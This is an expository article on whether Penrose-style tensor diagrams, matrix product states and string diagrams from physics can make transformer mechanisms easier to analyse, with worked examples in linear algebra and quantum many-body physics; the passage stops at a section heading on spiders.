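# Can diagrammatic tensor calculus from physics make transformer mechanisms easier to analyze?

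## Tensors, their diagrams and the transformer

Graphical tensor notation is a way of drawing calculations on arrays of numbers. Each array is drawn as a shape with one line for each of its indices. A line joining two shapes means that the arrays are multiplied and summed over a shared index. Roger Penrose introduced the notation in 1971, and physicists now use it routinely for quantum systems. Since 2021, researchers have tried using it, and the related string diagrams of category theory, on the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's large language models.

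Most of what a transformer does is multiply large arrays together. Its developers fix the order of the multiplications, but training sets the numbers in the arrays, and nobody can tell what procedure the transformer carries out just by reading them. Researchers who want to recover that procedure spend a good deal of effort keeping track of which array multiplies which, along which index, and what comes out. Diagrams plainly help with this bookkeeping, but it is harder to say whether they also help researchers find the procedure.

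### Tensors and legs

In machine learning, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. A single number has no index, a vector has one and a matrix has two. Mathematicians define tensors more abstractly, as multilinear maps, but Taylor (2024) points out in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* that the two definitions agree once a basis is chosen. Taylor, a physicist, wrote the introduction for people who study neural networks.

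In a diagram, each index is a leg, so a vector is a shape with one leg and a matrix is a shape with two. Choosing a value for each leg picks out a single entry. For a tensor T with three legs, the values 0, 2 and 0 pick out the entry written `T[0,2,0]` in Python.

A tensor with $N$ legs, each taking $d$ values, has $d^N$ entries, so a tensor with ten legs of size ten has ten billion entries. People therefore rarely write out a many-legged tensor in full. Instead, they describe it as a tensor network, which is a set of smaller tensors joined together to represent the large one.

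### One contraction, written three ways

Joining two tensors along a shared index is called contraction. Take two small matrices:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 5 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

With indices, their product is

$$C_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij} B_{jk}$$

The top left entry of $C$ is $1 \cdot 0 + 2 \cdot 5 = 10$. The other three follow in the same way:

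$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 5 \\ 20 & 11 \end{pmatrix}$$

In NumPy, the standard Python library for arrays, `einsum('ij,jk->ik', A, B)` gives the same result. The letters before the arrow name the indices of each input, and the letters after it name the indices of the output. The function sums over j because j is missing from the output. Its name is short for Einstein summation, and it has been part of NumPy since 2011.

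The diagram has two circles side by side, A on the left and B on the right, each with one leg pointing left and one pointing right. A's right leg and B's left leg both stand for j, so they join into a single line. Two loose ends remain, i on the far left and k on the far right, so a reader can see without doing any arithmetic that the result is a matrix. Joining these ends as well closes the drawing into a ring with no loose ends, so the result is a single number. That number is the trace of $C$, the sum of its diagonal, $10 + 11 = 21$.

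The identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was, has a drawing of its own: a bare line with no shape on it. The convention does some work, because anyone can insert an identity matrix on any line, or remove one, and the drawing does not change. Two shapes that sit next to each other without touching form an outer product, in which every entry of one multiplies every entry of the other. An example from Yang and Shan (2026), in *Formalizing einsum with Named Tensor Notation*, uses the vectors (3, 2) and (20, 10):

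$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 20 & 10 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 60 & 30 \\ 40 & 20 \end{pmatrix}$$

Tensor diagrams and einsum calls are two notations for the same operations. Barbiero (2026), in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, describes the match as one to one and uses it to translate whole models from drawing to code. In the call `einsum('i,i->i', a, b)`, i appears in both inputs and in the output, so the vectors are multiplied entry by entry, and (3, 2) and (20, 10) give (60, 20). But an ordinary joined leg would sum those two entries and give 80. Taylor's notation therefore represents the entry-by-entry product with a junction where three lines meet. The junction is a tensor equal to 1 where all three indices agree and 0 everywhere else.

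Programmers used einsum for years before *The Syntax and Semantics of einsum* (Wenig, Blacher and colleagues, 2025) defined it exactly. Under that definition, each entry of the output is a sum of products, with one product for every way of assigning values to the letters that fits the entry's position. Each product multiplies the matching entries of the inputs. Without an exact definition, libraries came to handle einsum differently. According to Yang and Shan, the call that extracts the diagonal of a matrix works in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, but causes an error in another library, Semiring Einsum.

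### Rank and the singular value decomposition

In linear algebra, the rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its columns span. Both columns of the outer product above are multiples of (3, 2), so its rank is 1, and multiplying it by any vector gives a multiple of (3, 2). Programmers sometimes use "rank" to mean the number of indices, but the linear algebra meaning matters more for neural networks.

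The singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the input and output directions of any matrix by factoring it as $M = U D V^{\top}$. Roughly, $V^{\top}$ turns the input onto a new set of perpendicular axes, the diagonal matrix $D$ stretches or shrinks along each axis by a factor called a singular value, and $U$ turns the result onto the axes of the output. In a diagram, one shape with two legs becomes a row of three shapes, and the lines between them carry one value for each direction in use. The SVD also expresses $M$ as a sum of outer products, each weighted by its singular value. The rank of $M$ is the number of nonzero singular values.

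The matrix $A$ from the worked example has rank 2, but only just. Its singular values are about 5.46 and 0.37. Dropping the smaller one leaves a single outer product that is already close to the original:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1.27 & 1.81 \\ 2.88 & 4.09 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

No other rank-1 matrix comes closer, because keeping the $k$ largest singular values gives the best rank-$k$ approximation under any of the usual measures of error (the Eckart-Young theorem). Factoring a rank-1 2-by-2 matrix doesn't reduce the number of entries, but a 768-by-768 matrix of rank 64 has 589,824 entries and splits exactly into two factors with 98,304 between them. GPT-2 contains matrices of exactly this size and rank.

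### The parts of a transformer

A transformer language model takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is small by present standards but has the same basic architecture as its successors. It has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and handles up to 1,024 tokens at a time. Taylor drew all of GPT-2 as one diagram in *Graphical tensor notation for interpretability*, the web version of the introduction.

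The first part is the embedding, a matrix that turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. The model adds a second vector that depends on the token's position in the text. The sum is the initial value of the residual stream, the vector at each position that every later layer takes its input from and adds its output to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the stream to a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

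Two kinds of layer then alternate. An attention layer moves information between positions. It contains several heads, twelve in GPT-2, which work independently and add their results together. Each head has four learned matrices, and it works as follows:

1. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each turn the 768 numbers at a position into a shorter vector of 64.
2. For every pair of positions, the dot product of the query at one and the key at the other gives a score. The model throws out scores for tokens that come later in the text.
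3. The softmax function turns the scores at each position into positive weights that add up to 1. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12.
4. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and the output matrix $W_O$ turns the average back into 768 numbers, which go into the residual stream.

If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $P_{ij}$ is the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the head adds

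$$h_i = W_O \sum_j P_{ij} \, W_V \, x_j$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ appear here only as a product, as do $W_Q$ and $W_K$ in the scores. Elhage and colleagues therefore study two combined matrices for each head, the OV circuit (what the head copies) and the QK circuit (where it attends).

The other kind of layer is the feed-forward layer, also called an MLP. It processes each position separately. One matrix expands the position's vector, typically to four times its length. An activation function then changes each entry separately, and a second matrix maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the layer's neurons. Without the activation function, the two matrices would combine into a single matrix, and the expansion would achieve nothing.

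Before each layer, a normalization step rescales the vector at every position to a standard size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns each vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 scores, one per token, and a final softmax converts them to probabilities. Nearly every step in this list is a contraction. The exceptions are softmax, the activation functions and normalization, which Taylor draws as bubbles around part of the diagram.

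### What mechanistic interpretability tries to do

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the procedure inside a trained network. Elhage and colleagues compare this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: split the network into simpler parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis.

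The procedures researchers find in networks can be strange. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned to add numbers modulo a fixed number, as one adds hours on a clock. It used a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would. Researchers understood this only after the network had learned to do it.

Two of the largest groups in the field have since moved away from full reverse engineering. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, announced that the Google DeepMind team had turned to problems where it could measure progress directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to matter for safety within about 18 months. Tensor diagrams fit more naturally with the older programme, whose goal was an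 exact account of how the parts of a network fit together.

### The argument for the notation

Taylor's case starts from the observation that deep learning consists almost entirely of operations on tensors, so anyone who wants to understand it had better be able to follow those operations. Written out in full, with a step that usually stays implicit, the argument has three premises:

1. A transformer's computation consists mostly of tensor contractions.
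2. Diagrams display the structure of contractions and support reasoning about it.
3. The mechanisms that a transformer learns lie in the structure so displayed.

If all three are true, people who draw transformers as diagrams should find their mechanisms more easily.

The claim that contractions dominate has stronger support when measured by arithmetic operations than by running time. In *Data Movement Is All You Need*, Ivanov, Dryden and colleagues (2020) measured the training of one layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. Contractions made up 99.80 percent of the arithmetic but only 61 percent of the running time. Softmax and normalization accounted for 0.17 percent of the arithmetic and 25.5 percent of the time, and entry-by-entry operations took up the rest. Newer chips have widened the gap because their makers have sped up matrix multiplication far more than anything else. In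 *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculate that the exponentials in softmax take as many clock cycles on Nvidia's B200 as the matrix products of attention, 1,024 each for a typical block of work.

An operation's share of the arithmetic or running time does not show how much it affects the output. Softmax is a tiny fraction of the arithmetic in an attention head, but it determines which positions the head draws on. The argument would be weaker if we found that the behavior we want to explain comes mostly from softmax, normalization and the activation functions, while the contractions do little more than carry vectors from one of these to the next.

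The best supported of the three premises is that diagrams make contractions easier to follow, at least for small cases. Barbiero gives the formula $\sum_i \sigma(x_k w_{kri})\, t_{krij}$, where $\sigma$ is an activation function. The model it describes handles each input feature $k$ separately, but a reader has to check every factor to notice. Barbiero also drew Steerling-8B, a language model designed to be interpretable, and turned the drawing into 33 lines of code. The drawing makes the model's residual stream obvious.

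However, these are worked examples chosen by people who already liked the notation. Neither Taylor nor Barbiero timed readers on the same problem with and without diagrams, and Taylor allows that the enthusiasm "may just be my preference." The premise that diagrams make analysis easier would fail if people who work with indices or code were just as quick and made no more mistakes. It would also fail in practice if diagrams of realistic models grew too large to take in, which Barbiero concedes happens quickly for full frontier architectures. Barbiero suggests pairing small tensor diagrams with a coarser kind of chart. Masking and other discrete operations also need ad hoc additions to the notation.

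The argument depends most on the premise about learned mechanisms, which is also the least secure. A diagram of GPT-2 looks the same before and after training because its shapes and lines show only the architecture. Everything the model has learned is in the values of the tensors that the shapes represent. "Structure" therefore has to mean more than the drawing. It could mean that a few paths through the diagram carry most of the effect, that some of the matrices have low rank, or that a tensor splits into simpler factors.

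There is some evidence for this sort of structure. Elhage and colleagues traced a path through two attention heads to explain how certain small transformers continue a repeated phrase. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, in many cases, some of the units that causally affect a model's behavior are products of two vectors, one for an item and one for the role it fills. A tensor diagram can represent such a product directly.

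Other evidence suggests that the shapes in the diagrams are the wrong units of analysis. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because single heads often do several unrelated jobs and some representations seem to span more than one layer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) takes the same view. Researchers at the company Goodfire have recently argued that neurons are good units after all. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons and circuits are its legible building blocks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, report that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described briefly.

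Both positions are awkward for diagrams. If the real units cut across heads and layers, they don't match the shapes in the standard drawing, and someone has to find a better way to split the network before drawing it. If the real units are single neurons, the drawing combines thousands of them into one leg, with each neuron as a single index value. A diagram can show one neuron by fixing the leg to that value, but someone has to know which value to fix.

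### Four kinds of help

"Easier to analyze" can mean several things, and success at one of them says little about the others.

*Reading* means seeing structure faster than one could from indices or code. Taylor's example is a contraction of ten tensors over thirteen indices. The einsum call is a long string of letters that a reader has to match up by hand, while the diagram is a ladder with five rungs and no loose ends, so the reader can see that the result must be a single number.

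*Proving* is redrawing a diagram in a way that counts as a valid step in a proof. The ring made from $A$ and $B$ can be read starting from either shape. Starting from $A$ gives the trace of $AB$ and starting from $B$ gives the trace of $BA$, so the two traces must be equal. In the worked example, $BA$ is a different matrix from $AB$, with 3 and 18 on its diagonal, but its trace is also 21. Rules for rewriting einsum expressions allow the same kind of proof in text. Yang and Shan checked a set of these rules in Lean, a program that verifies proofs. One rule covers swapping the order of an einsum and an operation that repeats a tensor along a new index. In their example, one order gives an entry of 540 and the other gives 270, because the first sums over two identical copies, so the rule has to include a factor of 2 to make the results equal.

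*Computing* means reducing the work a calculation takes, or making it possible at all. Wenig and colleagues illustrate this with the product $ABv$ of two matrices and a vector. For matrices with 768 rows and columns, multiplying $A$ by $B$ first takes about 454 million multiplications in all. Multiplying $B$ by $v$ first takes about 1.2 million and gives the same answer. The order matters even more for Taylor's ladder. Contracting one whole side first creates a tensor with a leg for every rung, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the ladder's length. Contracting the ladder rung by rung never requires a tensor with more than three legs.

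*Discovering* is finding a mechanism that nobody knew about. The usual example is the induction head, an attention head that works with a head in an earlier layer to find the previous occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. Elhage and colleagues identified it in 2021 after rewriting small transformers as sums of tensor products, using equations and informal flowcharts rather than Penrose's notation. Taylor drew the induction head as a tensor diagram in 2024, when the mechanism was already well known, so the diagram helped with reading it rather than discovering it.

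## Tensor networks in physics and why they worked

Physicists have drawn tensors as diagrams for more than half a century. Particle physicists use the diagrams to do algebra by hand. Physicists who study long rows of interacting quantum particles use them to organize computer calculations, and the success of those calculations is the main reason to hope for similar success with neural networks.

### Birdtracks

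Penrose invented the notation to keep track of the indices on tensors. *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (Waseem, 2024) mentions reports that Penrose was drawing the diagrams as a graduate student in the late 1950s, long before the 1971 paper.

*Birdtracks for SU(N)* (Keppeler, 2017) introduces the method with the cross product of three-dimensional vectors. The cross product depends on a tensor $\varepsilon$ with three legs, each of size three. Its entry is 1 if the indices are 1, 2 and 3 in cyclic order, −1 if they run the other way, and 0 if any two are equal. Attaching the vectors $a$ and $b$ to two of the legs leaves one leg free, so the result is a vector, $a \times b$.

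Now join two copies of $\varepsilon$ along one leg, and suppose the shared leg has the value 3. The two loose ends on the left copy must then have the values 1 and 2 in some order, or the entry is zero. The same goes for the right copy. The two pairs of loose ends therefore always match, either in the same order or swapped, and a swap changes the sign:

$$\sum_m \varepsilon_{ijm}\,\varepsilon_{klm} = \delta_{ik}\delta_{jl} - \delta_{il}\delta_{jk}$$

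Here $\delta$ is the identity matrix, drawn as a bare line. Two joined vertices can therefore become a pair of parallel lines minus a pair of crossed lines.

The double cross product $(a \times b) \times c$ has exactly this pair of vertices in the middle. After the substitution, one drawing has a line from $a$ to $c$ with $b$ left over, and the other has a line from $b$ to $c$ with $a$ left over:

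$$(a \times b) \times c = (a \cdot c)\,b - (b \cdot c)\,a$$

Most students try to memorize this formula. The index version of the proof uses the same substitution but requires the reader to keep track of five indices.

Diagrams save more work on larger problems. In quantum chromodynamics, the theory of quarks and gluons, every process has a numerical factor that depends only on the theory's symmetry group, SU(3). Keppeler gives a rule for removing any internal gluon line from a drawing for the general group SU(N). The rule replaces the drawing with the sum of two simpler ones, the second multiplied by $-1/N$. For a quark that emits a gluon and reabsorbs it, the first drawing contains a closed loop, which equals $N$, and the second contains no loop. The factor is therefore $N - 1/N$, times a constant that depends on convention. If the constant is 1/2, a common choice, the factor for SU(3)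 is 4/3.

*Group Theory* (Cvitanovic, 2008) finds the factor for a much larger gluon diagram. This can be done with tables of coefficients, but it is easier to "doodle oneself to the answer in a few lines." For SU(n) the answer is $2n^2(n^2+12)$, or 378 for SU(3). For $E_8$, the largest of the exceptional symmetry groups, the diagram involves eight copies of a tensor with about 2.5 million elements, and direct evaluation is tedious even on a computer. The drawings are called "birdtracks", a name that comes from the physicist Bernice Durand, who wanted to know what the squiggles on the blackboard were. Feynman diagrams stand for integrals that physicists then evaluate by other means, whereas a birdtrack calculation consists of drawings from start to finish, as *Group Theory* emphasizes.

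The drawings deserve only part of the credit for this. Cvitanovic blames the difficulty of the older approach on its explicit coordinates, which don't affect the final answer. Birdtracks avoid coordinates, but another notation could too, and Cvitanovic invites anyone who has a more elegant one to use it. The approach did produce a new result, a triangular arrangement of Lie algebras (the algebras behind continuous symmetries) that puts all the exceptional ones in a single series. Even so, Cvitanovic describes his book as not very different in essence from Eugene Wigner's 1931 classic. Birdtracks also haven't become the standard method in the field, and *Simplification Rules for Birdtrack Operators* (2016) suggests that they lacked practical tools for manipulating the drawings.

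### What one cut reveals

In quantum many-body physics, the size of the tensors is a harder problem than bookkeeping. Fully describing a row of 50 spins, each with two basic states, 0 and 1, requires a number, called an amplitude, for every string of 50 zeros and ones. The squared magnitude of an amplitude is the probability of observing its string. The amplitudes form a tensor with 50 legs of size two, which has $2^{50}$ entries, or about $10^{15}$. Storing them at 16 bytes each would take about 18 petabytes, and every additional spin doubles the total.

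Whether this tensor has a shorter description depends on how its parts relate. If we cut the line of legs in two and group the legs on each side, the tensor becomes a matrix with a row for each string on the left and a column for each string on the right. Like every matrix, it has a singular value decomposition.

Two spins are enough to see what the singular values mean. In the state $|00\rangle$, both spins are certain to be 0. In the state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$, they are equally likely to be both 0 or both 1. The matrices are

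$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix for $|00\rangle$ has singular values 1 and 0. It is the outer product of one vector for the left spin and one for the right, so each spin can be described completely on its own. Physicists call this a product state. The matrix for $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ has two singular values of about 0.71, so it cannot be written as a single outer product. The spins are entangled, meaning that no pair of separate descriptions reproduces their joint state.

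The squares of the singular values add up to 1, as probabilities do, and their entropy measures the entanglement across the cut:

$$S = -\sum_a s_a^2 \log_2 s_a^2$$

The product state has an entropy of 0 bits and the entangled state has 1 bit, the most that two spins can have. Keeping only the largest singular value loses none of the total weight in the product state but half of it in the entangled one. Most states lie in between. For example, if the squared singular values are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is about 0.08 bits, and dropping the smaller value loses one percent of the weight.

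### The matrix product state

A matrix product state applies the same decomposition at every cut along the row. Schollwöck (2010), in *The density-matrix renormalization group in the age of matrix product states*, builds one from the left:

1. Arrange the amplitudes as a matrix with 2 rows, one for each value of the first spin, and $2^{49}$ columns.
2. Take the singular value decomposition $UDV^{\top}$. The factor $U$ becomes the first tensor of the chain, with one leg for the first spin and one for the new internal index, or bond.
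3. Multiply $D$ and $V^{\top}$ back together. Group the bond with the leg of the second spin, which gives a matrix with at most 4 rows and $2^{48}$ columns.
4. Decompose this matrix in the same way, split off the second tensor, and continue to the right end.

In the drawing, one wide box with fifty legs turns into a line of fifty small circles. Each circle has a vertical leg for its spin and horizontal legs that join it to its neighbors. Fixing the vertical legs to a particular string $\sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_{50}$ leaves one matrix per spin, with a row vector at the left end and a column vector at the right. The amplitude is their product:

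$$c_{\sigma_1 \ldots \sigma_{50}} = A^{\sigma_1} A^{\sigma_2} \cdots A^{\sigma_{50}}$$

Take the state in which all fifty spins are 0 or all fifty are 1, with equal amplitudes. Two matrices are enough for every spin in the middle of the chain:

$$A^0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If a string mixes zeros and ones, its product contains both matrices, so its amplitude is zero because $A^0A^1$ is zero. The first and last spins are perfectly correlated, even though the bonds in this chain have a size of only 2.

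Most states are not so obliging. The construction works for any state at all, but in general the bonds double in size at every step towards the middle of the chain, where they reach $2^{25}$, or about 34 million. An exact chain of that kind saves nothing. The saving comes from truncation, which keeps at most $\chi$ singular values at each cut. The number $\chi$ is the bond dimension. Each tensor then has at most $2\chi^2$ entries, and the whole chain has at most

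$$50 \cdot 2 \cdot \chi^2$$

With $\chi = 20$ this comes to 40,000 numbers instead of $10^{15}$.

Schollwöck also shows that the squared error in the state is at most twice the total weight that truncation discards across all the cuts. If each of the 49 cuts loses one part in a hundred million, the squared error is below one in a million, but if each loses half the weight, the result is useless. The diagram is the same line of fifty circles in both cases, so telling them apart requires the singular values.

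### White's method

In 1992 Steve White introduced the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG), an algorithm that finds good compressed states without writing out the full tensor. It searches for the ground state, the state of lowest energy, which largely determines how a material behaves at low temperature.

The calculation begins with a chain short enough to solve directly and inserts new spins in the middle, between a left block and a right block. At each length, the computer finds the chain's ground state and ranks each block's possible states by their weight in that ground state. It keeps those with the largest weights, typically some hundreds or a thousand, and drops the rest. The weights are the squared singular values across the cut, so no other set of the same size would approximate the current ground state better.

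Once the chain reaches its full length, the cut sweeps back and forth along it, and the computer redoes each truncation using its latest description of the rest of the chain. These sweeps can change the physical conclusion as well as improve numerical accuracy. Schollwöck describes a model of electrons on a ladder of 2 by 60 sites, in which the growth stage alone indicated circulating currents along the whole length, a sign of a special kind of order. After six or seven sweeps, the currents decayed exponentially away from the end where the physicists had introduced them. The early truncations had kept the states that mattered for a short ladder instead of those needed for a long one.

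With sweeps, the method is very accurate. *Density Matrix Renormalization*, a review, reports a precision of $10^{-10}$ for the ground state energy of chains of hundreds of spin-1 particles, which have three basic states each. Another review, *New Trends in Density Matrix Renormalization*, credits White and Huse with an early benchmark on the same model. They found that lifting the chain out of its ground state takes an energy of 0.41050 in units of the coupling between neighbors.

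White developed DMRG without drawing tensor networks. *A class of ansatz wave functions for 1D spin systems* later showed that when the growth procedure converges, the ground state it produces has the form of a matrix product. Others had already reached this form by other routes. *Entanglement and tensor network states* (2013) reports that it was discovered several times independently, including in mathematics, where it is called a tensor train. Few DMRG users paid much attention to the matrix product form until about 2004, because it hardly helped with ordinary ground state calculations.

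According to Schollwöck, the description later opened the way to simulating how states change over time and how they behave at finite temperature or in infinitely long chains. These extensions were hard to see when the method was described in terms of blocks. Schollwöck also praises the graphical notation because it produces the permitted operations almost automatically and "essentially enforces correctness." The diagrams therefore helped physicists read and extend the method, but they did not contribute to its original computational gain.

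### Why the singular values fall

Truncating to a few hundred states out of many trillions would badly misrepresent almost any quantum state. A random state of 50 spins has nearly 25 bits of entropy across its middle cut, which is close to the maximum. Carrying $S$ bits of entropy across a cut requires a bond dimension $\chi$ of at least $2^S$, so a random state would need a bond dimension of many millions.

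In the ground states of many systems, by contrast, the entropy of a region grows with the size of its boundary rather than its volume, a pattern physicists call an area law. A block in a chain has only one or two boundary points, however long it is. An area law for a chain therefore means that the entropy stays below a constant as the block grows, as *Area laws for the entanglement entropy* (2008) explains.

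Hastings (2007) proved in *An Area Law for One Dimensional Quantum Systems* that such a constant exists for a broad class of chains. The theorem assumes that each spin interacts only with others within a fixed distance, that the interactions have limited strength, and that the chain has a unique ground state with an energy gap, meaning that the next energy level is higher by at least a fixed amount. The bound on the entropy depends on the gap, the interactions and the number of states per site, but not on the length of the chain.

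The proof works by contradiction. Suppose that the entropy across some cut exceeds the bound. Two neighboring stretches of the chain near the cut, each of length $l$, must then share some information. Their joint entropy is therefore lower than the sum of their separate entropies. If $S_l$ is the largest entropy of any nearby stretch of length $l$, then for long stretches, roughly,

$$S_{2l} \le 2S_l - \frac{l}{\xi'}$$

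where $\xi'$ is a length that depends on the gap and the interactions. Dividing by $2l$ shows that the entropy per site falls by at least $1/(2\xi')$ each time the length doubles. After enough doublings it would be negative, which is impossible, so the supposition must be false.

Hastings then showed that matrix product states approximate these ground states well. *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* (2014) notes that the bond dimension needed grows at most polynomially with the length of the chain. The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that White's algorithm will find it. The bound on the entropy grows exponentially with the correlation length, the distance over which spins influence one another. One might expect linear growth, but Hastings suggests that the bound may be reasonably tight.

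Distant spins in a gapped chain are nearly uncorrelated, but that alone does not explain why the chain's state compresses well. Hastings points to states whose correlations decay quickly but whose entanglement is large. The chain of all zeros or all ones, by contrast, has perfect correlation at any distance and just 1 bit of entropy at every cut. Entropy is also an imperfect guide to how well a state compresses. Schollwöck notes that theorists can construct sets of singular values for which it is misleading, so it is safest to look at the singular values themselves.

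The method's limits also depend on how entropy grows. At a critical point, where the gap closes, the entropy of a chain grows with the logarithm of its length. The bond dimension then grows as a modest power of the length, and Schollwöck puts the practical limit at around a thousand sites. In two dimensions, an area law still lets the entropy grow with the width of the system, so the bond dimension grows exponentially with the width. DMRG can therefore handle small patches and long, narrow strips, but not large sheets. In 2014, *Quantum Hamiltonian Complexity* called the existence of an area law above one dimension arguably the most important open question in the field. A proof would not make a single chain of tensors a good description of a large sheet.

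White's algorithm works because the ground states of many one-dimensional systems have little entanglement across any cut. A diagram can show this physical property with a small number on each bond, but labeling the bonds this way does not make a more entangled state fit the chain.

### Networks that are hard to contract

A compact network is not much use if nobody can calculate with it, but this is rarely a problem for chains. The overlap of two states, a number that measures how similar they are, is a ladder-shaped network with one state along each side and a rung for every spin. For two 50-spin states with $\chi = 20$, contracting the ladder rung by rung takes about 1.6 million multiplications, which a laptop can do easily.

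For networks in general, however, choosing the best order of contraction is NP-hard, as Taylor points out. A fast method for choosing it would give us one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Carrying out the contraction is #P-hard (pronounced "sharp P"), so a fast general method would even let us count the solutions to all those problems quickly.

A small example shows why contraction amounts to counting. Suppose $x$, $y$ and $z$ are each 0 or 1, and we want to know how many choices satisfy both "$x$ or $y$" and "$y$ or $z$." The matrix $R$ has a 1 wherever its condition holds:

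$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Joining two copies of $R$ along $y$ gives $R^2$, and summing over $x$ and $z$ gives 5, the number of solutions (four with $y = 1$ and one with $y = 0$). With more variables and conditions, the same construction turns very hard counting problems into tensor networks.

The shape of a diagram gives some indication of how large the intermediate tensors will get. Contracting a chain never requires a large one, but contracting a square grid does. Contracting a 10-by-10 grid row by row creates a tensor with about ten legs, which has about $10^{13}$ entries if each leg has size 20. Taylor adds that simple rules for choosing the contraction order, together with approximations, usually get people relatively far. Physicists who work with grids depend on both.

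### What a trained network would need

The physics gives a fairly exact condition for repeating this success elsewhere. For a chosen tensor from the trained network and a chosen cut through its legs, the singular values should fall faster than in a random tensor of the same shape, and the network should behave the same way after the small ones are removed. The rank of 64 in GPT-2's attention matrices does not count as evidence, because the head size imposes it before training begins.

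No known theorem implies that this is likely. Hastings's proof of the area law assumes that spins interact only with nearby spins and that the system has an energy gap. An attention head can connect a token to any earlier token, and a trained transformer has no obvious equivalent of the gap. But measurements can come before a theorem, since White's method had been working for fifteen years before Hastings proved the area law.

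The bond dimension a tensor network needs depends heavily on which parts of the system each cut separates. Take 25 pairs of spins, each pair in the entangled state $(|00\rangle + |11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. If partners sit side by side, any cut separates at most one pair, and a bond dimension of 2 is enough. If all the left-hand partners come first and all the right-hand partners follow, the middle cut separates all 25 pairs, and an exact description needs a bond dimension of $2^{25}$. A chain of atoms has a natural order that avoids this problem, but the neurons in a layer don't, so researchers have to find a good arrangement before compressing them across a cut.

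## Diagrams that count as proofs: string diagrams and the ZX-calculus

Matrix product states reduce computation because of how quickly the singular values fall, which doesn't depend on the drawing. People who design quantum circuits, however, use diagrams in which every permitted change is a valid step in a proof, and some of these changes reduce the resources needed to run the circuit.

### Boxes, wires and permitted moves

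In a string diagram, each box represents a process and the wires on either side its inputs and outputs. Connecting the output of $f$ to the input of $h$ composes them in sequence, written $h \circ f$. Drawing $f$ above $g$ without connecting them composes them in parallel, written $f \otimes g$.

Suppose the upper wire carries the number 5 and passes through a box $f$ that doubles it and then a box $h$ that adds 3. The lower wire carries 4 and passes through a box $g$ that squares it and then a box $i$ that subtracts 1. We can work through one wire at a time, which gives 13 on the upper wire and 15 on the lower. Or we can run the two left-hand boxes together, which gives 10 and 16, and then the two right-hand boxes, which again gives 13 and 15. The interchange law states that the two methods always agree:

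$$(h \otimes i) \circ (f \otimes g) = (h \circ f) \otimes (i \circ g)$$

Anyone working with formulas has to know this law and apply it, but in the diagram both sides of the equation are already the same picture of four boxes. Waseem points out that the rules for moving brackets disappear in the same way. The order of boxes on a single wire still matters, since adding 3 before doubling would give 16 instead of 13.

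Lobski and Zanasi (2026), in *Layered Monoidal Theories I*, define a string diagram as the whole class of formulas that differ only by such structural laws. André Joyal and Ross Street had given the drawings a firm basis in 1991. As Wang-Maścianica and Khatri (2026) summarize the theorem in *Graphical einops*, the natural ways of deforming a diagram, such as sliding boxes along wires, match exactly the algebraic laws of a symmetric monoidal category. This is the mathematical name for a collection of processes that combine in sequence and side by side and whose wires can cross. If we can deform one diagram into another without changing what connects to what, the two formulas must be equal.

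The theorem covers only equations that hold for every possible choice of boxes. It does not cover the fact that doubling a number and then halving it gives back the original number, because that depends on what the boxes do. We add such facts as extra rules, each of which lets us replace one small piece of a diagram with another.

Flowcharts also have boxes and lines, but they have no agreed rules for when two of them are equal. Wang-Maścianica and Khatri observe that some deep learning papers draw data as boxes and operations as lines, others do the reverse, and some mix the two. Moving a box in such a chart may or may not preserve its meaning. Tensor networks have exact rules, but their lines are indices, and the network has no direction. A string diagram usually runs from inputs to outputs, and its boxes can be nonlinear functions such as squaring, which no contraction with a fixed tensor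 can represent. Parallel wires can also mean different things in tensor networks and string diagrams, which causes difficulties for neural networks.

### Spiders

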